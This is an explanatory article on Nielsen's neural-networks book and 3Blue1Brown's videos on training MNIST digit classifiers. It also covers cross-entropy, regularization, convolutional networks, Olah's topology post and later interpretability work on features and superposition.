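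| Nielsen, 30 hidden neurons | 100 | about 10% |
| Sanderson, two layers of 16 | not given | about 96% |

Nielsen's two good scores are slightly inflated because he chose them by their results on the test images. He reports the best of three runs and, for the first network, the best epoch within that run. Readers told him that results with 100 hidden neurons varied a lot and that some runs were quite a bit worse.

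3Blue1Brown rounds Sanderson's score and doesn't give the number of runs, so the table can't show which design is better. Sanderson adds that changing the hidden layers and making some other adjustments can raise the score to about 98 percent. These are respectable results for such short programs, but other methods can match them. Nielsen got 94.35 percent with a support vector machine, an established classification method, using a standard library's default settings. He cites a blogger who tuned one to above 98.5 percent.

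### When training fails

The two bad runs in the table look different to the person running the program. At a learning rate of 0.001, the count of correct images starts at 1,139, falls to 1,135 by the third epoch and then slowly rises to 2,142. That is worse than the 2,225 Nielsen gets without a network, by measuring how dark each image is and choosing the digit with the closest average darkness. But the count is rising, which suggests trying a larger learning rate. Nielsen gets better results at 0.01, and by raising the rate further he arrives at about 1 and then 3.

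At a learning rate of 100, the network classified 1,009 test images correctly after each of the first four epochs and 982 after each of the last three. The MNIST test set contains exactly 1,009 nines and 982 fours, so the network was probably answering 9 for every image at first and 4 for every image by the end.

The single neuron from the worked example shows how a network can get stuck like this. At a learning rate of 100, one update takes its weight from 2 to 8.25 and its bias from −1 to 11.5. The sum becomes 15.6 and the output is almost exactly 1. If the next example has the same input but a target of 0, the output is completely wrong, yet the sigmoid is so flat there that the update lowers the bias by only about 0.000016.

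A beginner whose network classifies the same number of test images correctly after every epoch can't easily tell what is wrong. Nielsen lists possible causes, including a bad random start, too few training images, too few epochs, an unsuitable network and even a learning rate that is too low. He concludes that debugging a neural network is an art, like debugging an ordinary program.

### Running the program now

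Nielsen wrote the program for Python 2, which the language's developers stopped supporting in 2020. Under Python 3 it fails immediately because its `print` commands lack the brackets that Python 3 requires. It also uses `xrange` and `cPickle`, which no longer exist under those names. `zip` now returns an iterator, which the programmer must turn into a list before the program can count or shuffle its items. Sanderson's copy has the same problems, and it also looks for the images in a folder on his computer.

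In the notes to his repository, Nielsen said he wouldn't update the code for Python 3, but he linked to a separate version for Python 3.8 to 3.10, which is easier for most people to use. Anyone who wants Nielsen's own files can get them from copies on other users' GitHub accounts. His licence lets people use, change and sell the code if they keep his copyright notice. University teachers were still using the code well after the videos came out. DePaul University's course notebook *NN578_network.ipynb* (2024) contains a slightly modified version.

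The larger digit networks at the end of the book are harder to run because their program, *network3.py*, depends on version 0.6 or 0.7 of the Theano library. Nielsen said he wouldn't adapt the program to later versions.

The basic program needs only the MNIST file and NumPy, a common library for matrix calculations. The reader loads the images, creates a network with the layer sizes `[784, 30, 10]`, and trains it for 30 epochs with mini-batches of 10 and a learning rate of 3.0. Nielsen said in 2015 that this first run would take a few minutes on a typical machine. To train a network of Sanderson's design instead, the reader only has to change the layer sizes to `[784, 16, 16, 10]`.

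## What Sanderson tells viewers to read next

Sanderson pointed viewers to Nielsen's book with all four videos. Under the first, on 5 October 2017, he lists "two neat things" about the book. It is free, so viewers who get something out of it might join him in donating, and Nielsen builds it around code and data that they can download and try. In the written lesson, Sanderson links to the book before he describes any neurons.

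The spoken recommendation comes near the end of the second video, published on 16 October, just after Sanderson admits that the trained network doesn't look for edges. He first asks viewers to pause and think about how they would change the network so that it did. He says it would be even better to read Nielsen's book, which provides code and data "for this exact example" and explains the code step by step. The match is not quite exact, because the hidden layers differ, but Sanderson did train his network with Nielsen's program. He also mentions his donation again.

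The third and fourth videos both came out on 3 November. In the third, also titled *Backpropagation, intuitively*, Sanderson mentions only "other resources". In that video's description, 3Blue1Brown names them and presents the fourth video as a bridge from the pictures to the formulas in Nielsen's book and on Chris Olah's blog. Under the fourth video, 3Blue1Brown links to Nielsen's chapter on backpropagation, his code, and Olah's August 2015 post on the subject.

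Olah's blog is the other source that appears in all of these lists. Sanderson also recommends the YouTube channel Welch Labs and the online journal Distill. He suggests the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville to anyone who has already "voraciously consumed" Nielsen, Olah and Welch Labs.

The last three items on the list under the second video are research papers, all of which Lisha Li discusses in the video's closing interview. In the first, researchers trained a network on a large set of images with shuffled labels. It reached the same accuracy on the training images as it did with proper labels, so it must have memorized them. In the second paper, a partial answer to the first, the network improved slowly with shuffled labels, almost in a straight line. With proper labels, it improved fast after a brief slow start, which suggests that it was finding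 real structure. The third paper, based on a much simplified network, suggests that the valleys where training tends to end are about equally good, which makes it less worrying that gradient descent may miss the deepest one.

### What the book adds to the videos

One commenter on 3Blue1Brown's first video complained on Hacker News that the series gave a good feel for neural networks but no idea how to write a training program, and asked how you actually change the numbers. The same person later said the fourth video came much closer to explaining this. Nielsen answers the question with working code, and he also sets exercises. One early exercise is to train a network with no hidden layer and see how well it does. Another is to add a layer that turns the ten outputs into a binary number. In the chapter on backpropagation, he states the method as four equations, proves two of them and leaves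 the other two to the reader.

Four more chapters follow in Nielsen's table of contents, and the videos cover little of what is in them. The third chapter, on improving the way networks learn, is the most useful next step for someone who has just run the first program. It begins with a neuron that is badly wrong and learns very slowly. The neuron has an input of 1, a weight of 2 and a bias of 2, so its output is about 0.98, and the target is 0. With the squared cost, the rate at which the cost changes with the bias is

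$$(a-y)\,\sigma'(z) \approx 0.98 \times 0.018 \approx 0.017$$

This is tiny because the sigmoid is almost flat there. Nielsen replaces the squared cost with the cross-entropy:

$$C = -\left[\,y \ln a + (1-y)\ln(1-a)\,\right]$$

When he differentiates this, the slope of the sigmoid cancels and leaves $a - y$, or 0.98. The correction is about 57 times larger, and a neuron now learns fastest when its output is furthest from the target.

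In the same chapter, Nielsen gives the better starting weights he promised earlier. He divides each random weight by the square root of the number of inputs, which is 28 for a neuron connected to 784 pixels. For an image with 100 bright pixels, the typical starting sum falls from about 10 to about 1.06, where the sigmoid still has a useful slope. After one epoch, his network gets almost 93 percent of the digits right instead of under 87. The final scores are about the same, so the new weights mainly speed up training.

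Nielsen then shows what memorizing looks like. He trains a network on only 1,000 images, and it ends up getting all of them right but only about 82 percent of the test images. His main remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights to the cost:

$$C = C_0 + \frac{\lambda}{2n}\sum_w w^2$$

Here $C_0$ is the original cost, $n$ is the number of training images, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty shrinks each weight slightly at every step unless the update from the training images offsets it. With $\lambda = 5$, a learning rate of 0.5 and 50,000 images, a weight with no such offset would lose about 22 percent of its size in one epoch. With regularization and 100 hidden neurons, Nielsen's network scores about 98 percent. Sanderson may have had this chapter in mind when he gave the same figure for an adjusted version of his own network.

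The next two chapters are more theoretical. In one, Nielsen uses pictures to argue that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. In the other, he asks why adding layers often doesn't help, a question that also applies to Sanderson's design. Nielsen's accuracy rises from 96.48 percent with one hidden layer of 30 neurons to 96.90 with two, then drops to 96.57 with three. One reason is that backpropagation multiplies by the slope of a sigmoid at every layer, and that slope is never more than 0.25, so the early layers tend to learn much more slowly than the later ones.

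In the last chapter Nielsen answers the question that Sanderson had asked viewers to pause over. His answer is the convolutional network, with its small shared detectors, which he improves one change at a time:

| Network | Test images right |
|---|---|
| One ordinary hidden layer of 100 neurons | 97.80% |
| With a convolutional layer added | 98.78% |
| With a second convolutional layer | 99.06% |
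| With ReLU instead of sigmoids | 99.23% |
| With extra training images, each shifted by one pixel | 99.37% |
| With larger final layers and dropout | 99.60% |
| Five such networks voting | 99.67% |

Dropout means switching off a random half of the neurons in a layer during training, so that the network can't rely too much on any one of them. The five networks together misread 33 images out of 10,000. Nielsen says some of those are hard for people too.

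The book's software and its survey of recent research have aged the most. The survey stops in 2015, two years before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Nielsen's reliance on sigmoids was already old-fashioned when he wrote. But the chapter on better learning has held up well. Language models are still trained with the cross-entropy, which in their case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next word. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

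Sanderson covered the cross-entropy himself almost nine years after the first videos. He explains in *Reinventing Entropy* that he had planned one video on why language models train with it, but the plan grew into three. He finds this funny because the cross-entropy is just one line of code in a training program. *But what is Cross-Entropy?* (Sanderson, 2026) appeared on 16 July and explains the formula through how much space data takes up when it is compressed using the wrong probabilities. The next lesson on the website is a guest video by Welch Labs, the channel Sanderson had recommended in 2017.

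### Olah's picture of bending space

Sanderson singles out one post on Olah's blog, *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014). Olah was a machine learning researcher at Google when the videos came out, and he later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. At the end of the post, he thanks Nielsen for his comments, so Sanderson's two favourite writers on the subject already knew each other's work.

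Olah uses networks small enough to draw. In the simplest case, each input is two numbers, which make it a point on a flat sheet, and the network has to separate red points from blue ones. With no hidden layer, it can only draw a straight line between them. A hidden layer first moves the points. Multiplying by the weights stretches, rotates or shears the sheet, adding the biases slides it, and a function like the sigmoid squashes it. The last layer still draws a straight line, but on the bent sheet. In one of Olah's animations, four hidden layers gradually unwind two spirals until a line can pass between them.

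At the end of the first written lesson, 3Blue1Brown recommends this as a "lovely visual explanation" of why a network needs something like a sigmoid. Without one, the layers could stretch and slide the sheet but not bend it.

Bending has limits, which is where topology comes in. Topology is the study of what stays the same when a shape stretches or bends without tearing. Olah proves that a layer with as many neurons as inputs never cuts or folds the sheet, provided that its weights don't flatten it. (The proof covers sigmoids but not ReLU, which sends all negative numbers to the same place.)

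Olah then considers a blue ring with a red disc inside it. No straight line separates them, and no number of two-neuron layers will help. If a layer collapses the sheet onto a line, some red and blue points land on top of each other. Otherwise, the ring still surrounds the disc. The network he trained on this problem got stuck at about 80 percent accuracy. A third neuron makes the problem easy because the layer can lift the disc into a third dimension, where a plane can pass between it and the ring.

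The argument is easiest to check in one dimension. Let the red points lie between −1/3 and 1/3, and the blue ones between −1 and −2/3 and between 2/3 and 1. A single sigmoid neuron keeps the points in order, or reverses them, so red always stays in the middle. Two neurons are enough:

$$h_1 = \sigma(20(x + 0.5)), \qquad h_2 = \sigma(20(x - 0.5))$$

The first neuron switches on as $x$ passes −0.5, and the second as $x$ passes 0.5. The difference $h_1 - h_2$ is at least 0.96 for every red point and at most 0.04 for every blue one, so the output neuron needs only a threshold of 0.5 to separate them. Nielsen also combines two steps to make a bump in his proof that networks can approximate any function.

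It is less clear how much of this applies to digits. Sanderson's first hidden layer reduces 784 numbers to 16, so it must lose information, and Olah's theorem doesn't cover it. Olah doubts that the set of all cat pictures completely surrounds the set of all dog pictures, though he thinks subtler tangles are plausible. He also concedes that a network can stretch the tangled parts very thin and still classify nearly everything correctly. His experiments with digits explored a different idea, that it may be unreasonable to require a network to separate classes with a straight line. He first took MNIST networks with an error rate of 1 percent, removed the last layer and classified each image by its nearest neighbours instead. The error rate fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But when he trained networks for nearest-neighbour classification from the start, the error rate fell only to 4 or 5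 percent.

### Distill and the missing edges

Olah and Shan Carter launched Distill, a peer-reviewed journal for machine learning research, in March 2017, a few months before the videos. Its diagrams were often interactive, so readers could change a setting and watch the result.

Viewers who went there after learning that Sanderson's network didn't detect edges as he had hoped would soon have found networks that matched his idea much better. Google's *Understanding the inner workings of neural networks* describes work from Distill on networks that classify photographs. Their early layers detected edges and textures, and later ones detected parts of objects, such as a floppy ear that made the answer "Labrador retriever" more likely. Those networks were convolutional and far larger than Sanderson's, so his hope was reasonable for image networks in general but wrong for the one he had built.

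In July 2021 Distill's editors announced a one-year break that they said might become permanent, and it became permanent. The editors were volunteers, and some had burned out. They had also begun to doubt that authors needed a journal, since authors could publish such articles on their own websites. The old articles remained online.

### From topology to directions

Olah has since moved away from the ideas in the post that Sanderson admired. In an online comment in May 2025, he wrote that topology hadn't helped him much in a decade of trying to understand networks. He had found two other ideas more useful: that a network represents a concept, or "feature", as a direction in the space of its activations, and that features connect into "circuits", which researchers can trace through the weights.

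Sanderson's chapters on language models draw on this later work. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) covers attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between words. Under the video, Sanderson recommends Anthropic's posts on transformer circuits and links to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), whose last and corresponding author is Olah. He credits the posts with leading him to picture two of the matrices in attention as a single combined step.

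Attention accounts for only about a third of the adjustable numbers in GPT-3, or 58 billion, according to *Transformer Attention Mechanism Explained* (2026). Most of the rest, about 116 billion, belong to blocks that Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, identify as the most basic kind of network from the 2017 videos. Their example is a neuron that helps to store the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball. They suppose that one direction stands for the first name Michael and another for the surname Jordan. The neuron measures how far the incoming list of numbers, $E$, points in each direction, and has a bias of −1:

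$$z = M \cdot E + J \cdot E - 1$$

The sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for Michael Phelps. ReLU turns any negative sum into 0, so the neuron is active only for the full name. When active, it adds the direction for basketball to the list. In the video version, *How might LLMs store facts*, Sanderson says that a conversation with Neel Nanda inspired this layout. Nanda, by then at Google DeepMind, had been one of Olah's co-authors on the 2021 post.

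Sanderson warns that real models are probably messier. A space with 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can differ slightly from 90 degrees, the number of directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A model could therefore store far more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Sanderson's demonstration in the video, with 10,000 directions in 100 dimensions, had a bug, and he explains in the written version that 100 dimensions are too few to keep that many directions so close to 90 degrees apart. A viewer named Nick Yoder calculated that GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions have room for over 40 billion directions at least 85 degrees apart. For further reading, Sanderson and Sun again refer viewers to Anthropic, this time for posts on sparse autoencoders,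 extra networks that researchers train to separate the mixed features.
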